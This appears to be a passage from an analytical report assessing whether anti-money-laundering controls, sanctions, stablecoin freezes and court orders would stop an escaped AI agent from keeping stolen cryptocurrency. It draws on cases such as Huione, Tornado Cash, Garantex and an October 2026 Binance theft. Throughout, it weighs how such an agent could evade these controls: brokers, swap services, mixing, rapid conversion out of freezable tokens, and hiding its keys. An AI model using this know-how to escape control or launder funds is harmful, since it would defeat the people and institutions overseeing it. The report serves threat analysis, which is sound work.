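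Both exchanges were under unusual scrutiny at the time. Binance had pleaded guilty in November 2023 to US charges over its money-laundering controls and had two court-appointed monitors. OKX had pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating an illegal money transmitter and had agreed to hire a compliance consultant. In May the US Treasury labelled Huione a "primary money laundering" concern, yet more than $161 million of the OKX total arrived after that.

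ICIJ traced this money using public information. It took addresses from a financial report that Huione had published and followed payments from three of them to more than 35,000 deposit addresses at the two exchanges. The totals are minimums, since Huione may have used other addresses.

These figures measure the money that arrived, not what the account holders cashed out. Binance replied, correctly, that it cannot block incoming deposits, and said that it investigates customers who deal with Huione. It didn't tell ICIJ whether it had frozen any of the money. OKX said it had restricted relevant accounts before the Treasury's announcement. It paused all dealings with Huione in October 2025, after ICIJ sent it detailed questions.

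Two Binance customer files help explain how such accounts survive. One has a photograph of a woman in front of a corrugated metal wall and gives an address in a rural Chinese village. Her account moved more than $7 million in USDT within months. The other is in the name of a 24-year-old woman from a village in Myanmar. Her account moved $2 million in nine months, which is more than a thousand times the country's average annual salary. At that rate, it could have moved the 100,000 USDT from the earlier example in about two weeks.

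Neither file had information on where the money came from. Erin West, a former prosecutor who reviewed the files for ICIJ, thought the accounts belonged to mules or to trafficking victims who had been made to open them. If she is right, the names and faces may well have been genuine, and the failure came later, when nobody asked why a villager was moving millions. An AI agent that recruited a mule would benefit from the same failure.

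Former compliance staff described why these questions go unasked. More than a dozen people who had worked at large exchanges told ICIJ and the *Toronto Star* that they could hardly keep up. A former analyst at OKX said staff had a few minutes for each alert. Alessio Della Santa, who worked on compliance at Binance until September 2024, said he spent time on cases involving two or three dollars and often couldn't see a customer's home address. OKX said it combines experienced staff with automated monitoring and reviews every alert thoroughly.

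It can also be hard to establish the source of a deposit that comes through a swap service. After North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they converted much of the ether to bitcoin through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains. Over ten days, five deposit addresses at Binance received more than $900 million in ether from THORChain. ICIJ found no evidence that the thieves controlled those accounts, and the ether had probably changed owners during the swaps. The tracing firm ChainArgos still argued that even a bad screening tool should have flagged the surge.

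Binance disputes the general picture. It reported that only 0.007% of its transaction volume in June 2025 was directly linked to illicit wallets. ICIJ later reported that this figure, which Binance had calculated from Chainalysis data, left out several categories of crime, including funds stolen in hacks. Binance said it had been open about the analysis's limits and that the figure's decline since 2023 was still real.

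Even a complete figure of this kind would not be enough to judge premise 4, because we would need to know what share of the criminal money sent to exchanges they block. Neither Binance nor ICIJ gives that share. Binance handled about $18.4 trillion in trades in 2023, so $408 million would be around 0.002% of a year's trading. But criminal money could make up that small a share of an exchange's trading even if the exchange accepted most of the criminal money sent to it.

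### Brokers who cash out for others

An agent that can't pass an identity check could sell its coins to someone who already has. Some brokers and laundering networks take cryptocurrency without asking who the client is or where the coins came from, and pay out bank money or cash using accounts in their own names or those of money mules.

FATF reports that a Cambodian financial conglomerate, which its references identify as Huione, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. In June 2025, Spanish police broke up a fraud network that had allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims, partly through exchange accounts under different names.

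British police announced in December 2024 that they had taken down two Russian-speaking networks, Smart and TGR, which converted between cryptocurrency and cash. Their clients included drug traffickers and ransomware groups. ICIJ found that TGR's Elena Chirkinyan had used an account at Kraken, a large American exchange, to help arrange bulk exchanges. A Smart member's wallet moved at least $40 million directly to and from Binance accounts between 2019 and 2021. A British officer who worked on the case said the networks had "heavy exposure to market-leading crypto exchanges".

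When people trade through a broker, the exchange checks the broker's identity instead of theirs. If the exchange examines the broker properly, it can cut off all the broker's clients at once, including any it doesn't know about. Otherwise, one verified account can serve hundreds of people who could not have opened their own.

The broker's fee would have to be very high to keep much of the money from an AI agent. An agent with $100,000 would keep $90,000 at a fee of 10%, and $70,000 at 30%. Being cheated by the broker is probably a bigger danger to the agent. Holding the coins in a smart contract wouldn't prevent this, because the contract can't detect whether a bank transfer has arrived, so somebody has to be trusted to report it. A gang or a long business relationship may discourage a broker from stealing from a human client, but unknown software has neither, at least for its first transaction.

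Cash is also less useful to an agent than to a human criminal, because an agent would need a person to collect and spend it. A broker who paid the agent's suppliers directly or sent the money to a company account would be more useful, but the agent would still have to find a cooperative human or a careless bank.

Some brokers have responded to controls by building their own alternatives. According to FATF, an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the Cambodian conglomerate, which then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Tether could not freeze that token, but holders would depend on the conglomerate, a money launderer, to redeem it.

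ICIJ found that money from Huione kept arriving at Binance at much the same pace after the Treasury publicly blacklisted Huione.

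## Sanctions, court orders and seizure

When the US Treasury labelled Huione a money-laundering concern, it warned banks not to deal with the firm but did not block its property. Governments have three stronger tools: sanctions listings, court orders and seizures.

### What each instrument can reach

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the US sanctions list. Since 2018 it has added listed parties' cryptocurrency addresses when it knows them. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*, a listing blocks all the party's property that is in the United States or held by Americans, and it extends to any company in which listed parties own at least 50%. Americans may not provide funds, goods or services to a listed party or accept any from it. Civil penalties can apply under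 strict liability, so a company may owe one even if it didn't know who its customer was.

A sanctions listing doesn't move or freeze any coins by itself. It works because exchanges, stablecoin issuers and other intermediaries fear the penalties for violating sanctions, and foreign ones fear that OFAC will list them too.

A court order requires a named firm or person to do something specific, such as hold funds, hand over records or transfer assets. Victims can ask for one without waiting for a government to act. The order is useless against a program that nobody operates, and a firm in another country may ignore it. Orders from different countries can also conflict. This problem arose in the Binance theft of October 2026, when an Abu Dhabi court gave US orders priority.

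In a seizure, the state takes control of the coins. If they are USDT, a warrant served on Tether may be enough. The Block's *Victims of Iran attacks seek court order for turnover of $344 million* (2026) reports that the FBI served Tether with a warrant in March 2025 and Tether transferred the equivalent USDT to the United States. In an Ohio case the next month, Tether reissued 4.34 million USDT to a wallet that the police controlled. Exchanges can hand over customers' coins in a similar way.

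Police who want to seize bitcoin or ether from a self-custody wallet need the secret key. They can get very large sums this way. Florida Bulldog (2026) reports that the United States has custody of bitcoin worth about $15 billion from a Cambodian scam operation. But police may have to find the key on a seized computer or persuade somebody to give it up. A prosecutor can offer a human thief a shorter sentence in return for a key, but that offer would mean little to an AI agent. If police found the machine running the agent, they might be able to copy the key from it, unless the agent kept the key in an isolated area of the processor.

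| Instrument | Who has to act | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions listing | Anyone under US jurisdiction, and foreigners who fear a listing of their own | Intermediaries who don't fear the penalties; new addresses that nobody has linked to the listed party |
| Court order | The firms or people it names | Programs without an operator; firms beyond the court's reach |
| Seizure | A cooperative issuer or exchange, or police who have the key | Bitcoin or ether in a self-custody wallet whose key the police can't get |

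### The listing of Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs without an operator. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, together with a code derived from a secret number. The user can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that they know the secret number behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change the program, so even they could not stop thieves from using it.

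OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Steptoe's *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry, the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions* notes that OFAC had never before sanctioned a decentralised program, and that many in the industry objected to sanctioning code instead of particular people. Six Ethereum users sued to challenge the sanctions.

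A lower court upheld OFAC's sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2023, but an appeal court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The law allows the Treasury to block "property", and the appeal court held that unchangeable smart contracts are not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, 2024). OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

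The ruling may not protect many other services. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many groups behind decentralised networks keep some control over them, and the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to those networks. The ruling also did not end the case against Tornado Cash's developers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

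### How much less people used it

People could still use Tornado Cash after the listing, but far fewer did. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, compared activity on Ethereum before and after the listing, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and average weekly withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell by about three quarters. The mixer's main websites had gone offline, and some exchanges had begun to block transactions with its addresses.

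*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a larger fall, of more than 90% within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. Its baseline looks too high, though. The paper gives an average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions, but counts only about 202,000 in total up to June 2025. Even if all of them had come before the sanctions, the average from January 2020 until the sanctions would have been under 1,500 a week. The paper may have used an unusually busy period for comparison, so 72% is the safer estimate of the lasting effect.

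The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool generally hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that all the Ethereum pools except the largest held more on average after the listing than before it. This comparison favours the later period, because the earlier one includes the months when Tornado Cash was new and held few deposits. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the listing, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and continued to shrink after the delisting. But their own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025. That suggests the loss was closer to a quarter than to two-thirds, and that the pools still held plenty of other people's ether for a thief to mix with stolen funds.

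The listing's effect on money laundering is less clear. Neither study separates stolen deposits from honest ones, and honest users had more reason to leave, so laundering may have fallen by much less than 72%. Cryptocurrency prices also fell sharply in 2022, and Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. They saw no clear revival after the delisting, but their data ends only three months later.

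### What the block builders did

Block builders are companies that assemble Ethereum's transactions into batches called blocks. During the first year of sanctions, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose. The lawsuit was still pending, and builders could reasonably doubt whether the listing applied to them. After the lower court upheld the listing in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including these transactions within weeks, by Brownworth and colleagues' count. Nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions then went through one company, Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks.

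Brownworth and colleagues take this as evidence that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, but it was still strong enough for someone laundering money. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a user who could rely only on Titan would have waited about two minutes on average. Every builder would have had to refuse these payments to stop them completely, including any new company that saw a business opportunity.

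Builders don't seem to have included these transactions for the money, because blocks containing them paid lower fees on average. The study attributes their choice to philosophical reasons. A larger fine might not deter builders with such convictions, though the reaction to the court ruling suggests that most builders comply once they think the law is clear.

### Garantex and its successor

Unlike Tornado Cash, the Russian exchange Garantex had a company, staff, customer accounts and wallets under its own control. OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three years. It suspended its services in March 2025, when Tether blocked its wallets and police in several countries took down its websites. According to The Insider, Garantex had said that USDT was the cryptocurrency its users wanted most.

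Garantex's customers soon had a replacement, Grinex, which OFAC described as Garantex's successor when it sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. The freeze had taken money from Garantex and interrupted its business, but the people behind the exchange still had their contacts and expertise.

Sanctions listing hurt Tornado Cash, a program with no operator, more than it hurt Garantex, a company, probably because they depended on different people. Tornado Cash needed a large number of users, and many of them feared US law. Garantex mainly served customers in Russia, where US law has little force. But it needed USDT it could use, so the freeze hurt it more than the listing had.

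### Do listed parties stop moving money?

Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, studied a wider range of targets, the 43 people and companies on OFAC's list in February 2024 that had known bitcoin addresses (387 in all). They compared each party's transactions before its listing with those in the following week, the following month and the whole period since. After the listing, these addresses received no more bitcoin for 21 of the 43 parties and sent none for 25. Zola and colleagues conclude that sanctions worked on about half of the parties.

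The effect looks stronger when measured by the amount of money moved. Parties listed for cybercrime moved about $8.3 billion through their addresses before the listings and about $3 million afterwards. For those listed for drug trading, the total fell from $120 million to $8 million. The earlier totals are larger partly because they often cover a much longer period, especially in the drug cases, many of which dated from October 2023.

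Neither measure can show whether the owners stopped doing business. The study follows only the listed addresses, so an owner who moved to a new address would count as a success for sanctions. The figures on incoming payments can overstate activity, because a party could receive bitcoin without having done anything.

Zola and colleagues could identify only about 8% of the addresses that received bitcoin directly from listed parties. Of those they identified, 97% belonged to exchanges and only one belonged to a mixer. Exchanges are probably easier to identify than most other recipients, but some listed parties seem to have sent bitcoin straight to exchanges, where staff could have compared the sending address with a public list.

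### The $344 million freeze of April 2026

Sanctions are much more effective when the target holds a token that its issuer can freeze. On 23 April 2026, Tether (2026) announced that it had frozen $344 million in USDT at two Tron addresses after receiving information from several US authorities. Blockhead's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT on Tron in Coordination With US Authorities* (2026) reports that this was Tether's largest freeze up to then. The next day, OFAC listed the addresses and linked them to Iran's central bank.

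Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the freeze as a result of the sanctions, according to Bernama's *US Treasury Announces New Sanctions Targeting Iran-linked Cryptocurrency Networks* (2026), but Tether says the freeze came first. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit date both to 24 April. The order matters because a public listing would have warned the holders to move their money. Crowdfund Insider's *OFAC Sanctions Cryptocurrency Addresses Linked to Central Bank of Iran, Freezes $344M* (2026) cites a TRM Labs estimate that the addresses had accumulated about $370 million, which would mean Tether froze about 93% of it. The holders made this easy by leaving so much money in USDT at two addresses instead of swapping it for ether.

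In May, people holding about $2.42 billion in unpaid US terrorism judgments against Iran asked a Manhattan judge to make Tether reissue the frozen tokens to them. Tether is based in El Salvador, but the plaintiffs argue that the court has jurisdiction because Tether keeps most of its reserves in New York, The Block reports. In July, a New York federal court allowed families of 9/11 victims to pursue the same money (Patti, 2026, *9/11 Families Cleared To Pursue Iran-Linked Crypto Assets*). If the plaintiffs win, victims of other crimes may find it easier to get frozen USDT from Tether, whether or not OFAC has listed the holder.

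### Listing an AI agent

OFAC normally lists people, organisations and their property. An AI agent that had escaped its owner would have no legal name or nationality and could not legally own anything. The money in its wallet might belong to the victims of a theft or to the company that deployed the agent. If the agent had earned the money after escaping, it might be unclear whether anyone owned it.

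The Tornado Cash ruling would not necessarily protect that wallet. The court relied on the fact that nobody could exclude others from using the mixer, whereas only someone with the secret key can spend the coins in a wallet. The agent itself is harder to sanction, because the objection to sanctioning code instead of people applies to it directly. OFAC could list a developer or company that had deliberately released the agent, but if the agent escaped by accident, there might be nobody who deserved to be listed.

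Listing the agent's addresses would be simpler. Tether and the large exchanges could block them as they do other listed addresses. The agent could create new addresses much faster than OFAC publishes updates, so the listing's effect would depend on how quickly tracing companies linked new addresses to old ones.

A ban on serving the agent could do more damage, because it would cover the computing power the agent might want to buy. A US hosting company could owe a penalty even if it had unknowingly rented servers to the agent, which would give hosting companies a reason to check their customers more carefully. The agent would still be hard to recognise, since screening software compares names and the agent would probably be using somebody else's.

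OFAC can also list those who help a listed party. Willkie's *OFAC designates Iran's largest digital asset exchanges* (2026) reports that OFAC listed Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, on 2 June 2026. Later that year, OFAC listed Siavash Kayvanpour, who ran an exchange called Shelbit, for supporting Nobitex and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. His addresses had sent more than $2 million to Nobitex. OFAC might do the same to a broker who cashed out for an AI agent, but the grounds it used against Kayvanpour cover only support for someone whose property is already blocked. If an agent can't legally count as such a person, the government might need an order aimed at the agent's conduct, such as a cyberattack, and at anyone who assisted it.

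The U.S. Department of the Treasury says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, not to punish. A person on a sanctions list can change course and petition for removal to get their bank accounts back. An AI agent that had never had a bank account would lose less from being listed and might have no way to petition. It might still avoid actions that put its money at risk, if it planned that far ahead, but there is no evidence yet on whether agents would respond to sanctions this way.

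Sanctions could still deter the people an agent relies on. The Tornado Cash program couldn't be deterred either, but its use fell by 72% because people were afraid to use it. However, a mixer needs thousands of users to work well, while an agent might need only one hosting company and one broker, and it could pay both extra to take the risk.

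## The Binance theft of October 2026 as a worked case

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest such theft on record. Tracing companies, stablecoin issuers, the FBI and courts in two countries all pursued the money. An AI agent that stole a smaller sum would probably face a slower response, but it would also have less money to hide.

The attackers spent months getting in, according to Binance's own report, summarised in The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). They used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool, compromised Binance's internal AI tooling, and eventually reached the systems that sign withdrawals. Binance found no sign that they had copied its secret keys, which they didn't need because Binance's own systems signed the payments. Most of the money left in about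 20 minutes, according to the tracing company TRM Labs, cited in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*.

Estimates of the loss differ by about 2%. Binance put it at about $6.3 billion and set aside $6.34 billion of its own funds to cover it, according to The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026). TRM Labs counted $6.36 billion on ten blockchains. Elliptic counted $6.43 billion on eleven, according to VOA's *Elliptic analytics say North Korea launders stolen Binance funds*. The extra blockchain may explain some of the difference, and the companies may also have used different prices. The calculations below use Elliptic's total because most of the later figures are also Elliptic's.

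### The race out of stablecoins

About 54% of the stolen money, or $3.47 billion, was in stablecoins that their issuers could freeze. According to VOA's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*, Elliptic found that the thieves swapped about $786 million of this for other coins before it could be frozen. TRM Labs estimated that issuers froze about $2.67 billion. Although these figures come from different companies, they add up to $3.46 billion, almost exactly the amount stolen in stablecoins. The issuers therefore froze about 77% of the stolen stablecoins.

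The freezes came quickly. On 30 October, the day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) already put the frozen total at about $3 billion, though TRM's count was roughly $2.7 billion. In a Justice Department statement reproduced in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, Todd Bratz of the US Secret Service said investigators had identified and frozen stolen funds "within minutes". That may be true of the first addresses, but $786 million still got away.

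Tether froze the most, more than $1.57 billion. Circle allegedly froze nothing after the Drift theft, but this time it froze all 823 million of the stolen USDC before the thieves could convert any, according to Elliptic's findings in *Binance'ten çalınan kriptolarda yeni ayrıntı*. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* reports that US prosecutors say Circle restricted the addresses voluntarily, and that a court order followed only on 12 November. The Secret Service may have asked Circle to act, which would fit Circle's stated policy of following directions from law enforcement.

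Far less of the $2.96 billion that was not in stablecoins was frozen or seized. Arbitrum's Security Council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, as it had frozen ether after the Kelp DAO theft. Elliptic's total for all frozen or seized funds is $2.85 billion, about $180 million more than TRM's figure for stablecoins alone. Even if all of that difference came from other coins, it would be only about 6% of their value. The overall freeze rate of 44% therefore depends heavily on which coins Binance held.

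A thief who rushes to swap stolen tokens before they are frozen loses money, because a decentralised exchange's pool gives a worse price the more someone sells at once. Suppose a pool holds $2 million in USDT and 1,000 ether, so that one ether costs $2,000. The pool's program usually keeps the product of the two balances constant, so a seller who puts in $200,000 in USDT gets about 91 ether instead of 100. This 9% loss is called slippage. Other traders would normally soon bring the pool's price back in line with the market, but a thief who waits for that before selling more risks having the remaining tokens frozen.

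The best figures on this cost come from the Tron blockchain, where the thieves took about $628 million. After Tether froze 378.7 million USDT there, they had roughly $249 million left and moved about $242 million of it within two days. They lost about $22 million of that, or 9%, to fees, slippage and price changes, according to an analyst cited in The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). The loss was about 12% on swaps through THORChain.

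Most of what the thieves sent from Tron to THORChain was TRX, Tron's own coin, which Tether can't freeze, so they apparently accepted a large discount even on money that was already safe. An AI agent that took the same 12% loss on $100,000 would keep $88,000, so the cost of escaping quickly is a weak deterrent compared with the freeze.

### Services that helped and services that refused

On 31 October the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean hacking group it also blames for the Bybit theft. North Korea has denied involvement through Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, according to Vardai in *DOJ moves to seize $1.2B from Binance hack, disrupts FaceStealer scam*.

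The FBI asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block transactions connected to the theft. It published 608 Ethereum addresses, 19 bitcoin addresses and one Solana address, but none on Tron, where the thieves were active that weekend. The list began going out of date almost immediately. By 2 November, Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets, or roughly one new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, the thieves could replace all 628 listed addresses in less than four and a half hours. A service that checked only the FBI's list would have missed most of the laundering, so it also needed tracing software to follow the money to new addresses.

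The FBI's alert named the operators of THORChain's nodes, the computers that jointly run the service. THORChain says on its website that it doesn't censor transactions or check identities. Its co-founder Chad Barraford replied that the operators knew nothing that wasn't already public, and didn't say whether they would block the listed addresses. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through THORChain by late November, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*. Elliptic cautions that the total may include some funds more than once. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned as much as $1 million in fees from these swaps.

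Barraford also argued that criminals would go elsewhere if THORChain shut down, and the Tron figures partly support this. The thieves sent $44 million out of Tron through THORChain, $48 million through Relay, $32.1 million through Chainflip and $16 million through Symbiosis. Blocking THORChain alone would have left the other three routes open, although the thieves might have lost more to slippage by moving the same amount through fewer services.

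Somebody at THORChain could probably have done something about the thieves. On 31 October, a technical fault made THORChain refund a deposit twice, which triggered an emergency pause. Chainalysis said the pause stopped everyone, including the thieves, from using most of THORChain's bridges. Trading was still halted on 10 of its 13 connected blockchains the next afternoon. Halting all trading is a much blunter measure than blocking a thief, and it mostly harms honest users. But the pause suggests that THORChain's openness to the thieves was partly a choice, and a regulator might treat the ability to pause as evidence that somebody controls the network.

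### Automated laundering without an AI agent

The speed of the laundering led some people to suspect that an AI agent was running it. By early November, the thieves had made more than 65,000 transactions through over 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains. Chainalysis, quoted in Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*, reported "laundering patterns we have not seen before" and attributed the volume of transactions to automation.

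Elliptic agreed that the laundering was automated but said that "nothing we have seen shows an AI agent making decisions." CoinTurk's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı* gives Elliptic's reasons. When a transaction failed, the software often resent it unchanged, whereas a capable agent might have worked out why and tried another route. The software also reused the same amounts and tested new routes with small payments before sending large ones. Elliptic thinks this fits scripts that people wrote and supervised. It left open who or what had chosen the services, including six bridges that the thieves started using within 100 minutes on 30 October.

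The ledger is better evidence of what carried out the transactions than of who planned them. If a person had asked an AI model to write the scripts or suggest a route, the ledger might look the same. A careful AI agent might also send small test payments. Elliptic's evidence counts against an agent that adapted to each failure, but it can't rule out a smaller role for AI.

The finding does show that thieves can launder money at this speed with ordinary scripts. An agent would gain little from being faster, because the thieves were already creating addresses much faster than the FBI could list them. The agent would be at a greater disadvantage later, when it had to find someone to turn the coins into bank money.

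The launderers also tried to make some of the money look like trading profit. Between 5 and 7 November, they spent about $90 each to create at least six meme coins (tokens whose price depends on internet attention) on the NEAR blockchain. Some wallets used stolen NEAR coins to buy the tokens, while other wallets in the same network sold them and collected the NEAR. The sellers could then pass for successful traders if an exchange checked only their most recent transactions. Elliptic detected the scheme because the network's own wallets had made all the sales. Only about $430,000 passed through these tokens, so this was more of an experiment than a main route.

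### What the courts could add

On 12 November, the US Justice Department said it had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the stolen money. On 23 November, it filed a civil forfeiture claim for more than $1.1 billion in USDC, asking a court to give the government ownership of the money as the proceeds of a crime. Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack* points out that the USDC was already under restraint, so it isn't newly recovered money.

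The claim is larger than the $823 million in USDC that Elliptic says the thieves took. The Justice Department describes the tokens as "proceeds and laundered funds", so the thieves may have converted other assets into USDC and then lost those too. If so, they made the mistake of moving at least $277 million into a token that Circle could freeze.

Circle told investigators that it can't move blocked USDC, but it has agreed to issue the US government the same amount in new tokens if the court orders forfeiture. Circle's lack of a standard process for returning frozen money may therefore matter less in future, at least when a government is willing to go to court.

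Binance obtained its own order in Abu Dhabi on 18 November, according to the company statement reproduced in InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) gives the date as 19 November. The order prohibits "persons unknown" from moving up to $6.5 billion in assets anywhere in the world. The court also lets Binance serve legal documents on them through the blockchain and notify other companies of changes to a live list of wallets holding stolen assets. The list had about 26,000 addresses, around 41 times as many as the FBI's first list.

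Despite the order's size, the thieves can still send coins from wallets they control. UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* reports that separate orders require companies including Circle and BitGo to keep identified assets frozen. Binance says some of its partners also need a court order before they can return frozen funds. The orders are therefore mainly useful for holding money that companies have already frozen and eventually returning it to Binance. The live list could also help companies freeze more, if the money reaches them.

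The Abu Dhabi court scheduled a hearing for 1 December on transferring assets that 18 companies had frozen. The court gave US orders priority, which matters because Binance and the US government both have claims on some of the same money. Binance's customers don't have to wait for the outcome, because the company has already replaced their coins.

### The account in late November

According to Elliptic, by about 20 November $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or seized and $2.35 billion remained in addresses linked to the theft. The other $1.23 billion was in neither category.

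Falling cryptocurrency prices could account for much of the missing $1.23 billion, so the thieves had not necessarily cashed it out. Elliptic and TRM Labs both found that the thieves had taken 18,270 bitcoin, which Elliptic valued at $1.48 billion, or about $81,000 each. Around 19 November, bitcoin was worth about $62,750, according to the price table in The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026), which is 23% less. TRM's early valuation of the thieves' holdings implies an ether price of roughly $2,200, and ether had since fallen 19%, to $1,775. If all the unfrozen money lost a fifth of its value, falling prices would account for about $720 million of the missing amount.

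| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Stolen, at prices around the time of the theft | 6.43 |
| Frozen or seized | 2.85 |
| Still in theft-linked addresses, about 20 November | 2.35 |
| Estimated fall in the value of unfrozen coins | 0.72 |
| Sent through coinjoins | 0.25 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.26 |

The remainder depends heavily on the assumed price change. It would be about $450 million if the unfrozen coins had lost 15% of their value, and about $90 million if they had lost 25%. It would also be larger if Elliptic still counted some of the mixed coins as in theft-linked addresses.

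Most of this remainder probably dates from the first few days. On 2 November, Elliptic's figures already left about $340 million unaccounted for, though bitcoin had fallen only a few percent and the thieves had put just $2.2 million through coinjoins. Cashing out hundreds of millions of dollars that quickly would have been difficult. Losses on rushed swaps are a likelier explanation for part of the gap. For example, a 12% loss on all $786 million of the stablecoins the thieves sold would account for $94 million. Errors in tracing or valuing the money could explain much of the rest.

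The thieves used coinjoins much more later in November. Elliptic's total rose from about $10 million on 9 November to at least $247 million around 20 November and then to $342 million. These are running totals, so they shouldn't be added together. They may also overlap with the THORChain figure, because the thieves could swap stolen tokens for bitcoin on THORChain and then mix the bitcoin.

The size of the theft made mixing harder. Early in the laundering, the thieves held more than 420,000 ether, nearly three times the roughly 148,000 ether in Tornado Cash's Ethereum pools in June 2025. They could hardly have hidden it all among other people's deposits, and by 9 November they had sent Tornado Cash only about 7,000 ether. An AI agent with $10 million would need to hide only about 5,600 ether at the mid-November price, which would be much easier.

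Elliptic has seen little evidence that anyone has turned the stolen coins into cash. Its co-founder Tom Robinson noticed that the coinjoins were increasingly happening at particular hours. He thinks the thieves may be handing the coins to launderers in China, although the timing alone can't prove it. Elliptic expects over-the-counter brokers and Chinese laundering networks to handle the cash-out, which would give exchanges another chance to block the money.

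Cashing out could take a long time. The Bybit thieves swapped 499,000 ether in ten days but needed several months to cash out, so it is too early to tell how much the Binance thieves will keep.

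## How often human exploiters have kept the money

Older thefts are a better guide than the Binance case to how much exploiters keep. In most of them, the victims have recovered nothing. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) counted 224 publicly disclosed thefts in the first half of 2026, and victims recovered money in only 16 of them. Other published recovery rates vary from about 4% to 20%, mainly because the publishers count different things.

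### Why the published rates differ

Suppose there are ten thefts, nine of $1 million and one of $91 million, and police recover only the $91 million. The recovery rate is 10% by incident but 91% by value. The rate by incident better predicts what would happen to an AI agent that took modest sums, because a few very large thefts dominate the rate by value.

The rate also depends on whether frozen money counts as kept. A thief can't spend frozen USDT, so a freeze supports premise 4 (that the controls usually hold) even if the victim waits years to be repaid. A rate measured within weeks of a theft leaves out both later seizures and later releases of frozen money. A rate for thefts isn't comparable with one for all illicit flows, because those include drug sales and payments to sanctioned parties, which may have no victim to report them.

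The publishers all have a commercial interest in the subject. Sypalo and Syrotin work for Global Ledger, whose software traces coins and scores their risk. SlowMist (2026) offers code audits, security monitoring and tracing tools. Both companies benefit from showing that theft is a serious problem and that tracing helps, so it is hard to guess in which direction they would be biased. Binance Research belongs to the Binance exchange, which has a clearer interest in showing that cryptocurrency is a bad place to hide criminal money.

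| Publisher and period | What it counts | Share of incidents | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Ledger, first half of 2025 | Recovered | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 4.6% of about $3.0 billion |
| Global Ledger, all of 2025 | Returned | Not given | 6.5% of $4.04 billion |
| Global Ledger, all of 2025 | Frozen | Not given | 9.5% of $4.04 billion |
| Global Ledger, first half of 2026 | Recovered | 16 of 224 (7.1%) | 10.9% of $1.32 billion |
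| SlowMist, all of 2025 | Frozen or returned | 18 of 200 (9%) | 13.2% of $2.94 billion |
| Binance Research, all of 2025 | Seized or frozen | Not applicable | About 11% of all illicit volume |

The 13.2% in the SlowMist row is the share of all money stolen in 2025 that was frozen or returned. SlowMist's *2025 Blockchain Security and AML Annual Report* lists 18 incidents in which nearly $387 million was frozen or returned out of $1.957 billion stolen, a recovery rate of about 20%. *Crypto Hacks Swipe Nearly $3 Billion In 2025 Despite Fewer Attacks* (Garcia, 2025) gives the year's total as $2.935 billion over 200 incidents. The 20% is not a typical recovery rate, because it leaves out the other 182 incidents.

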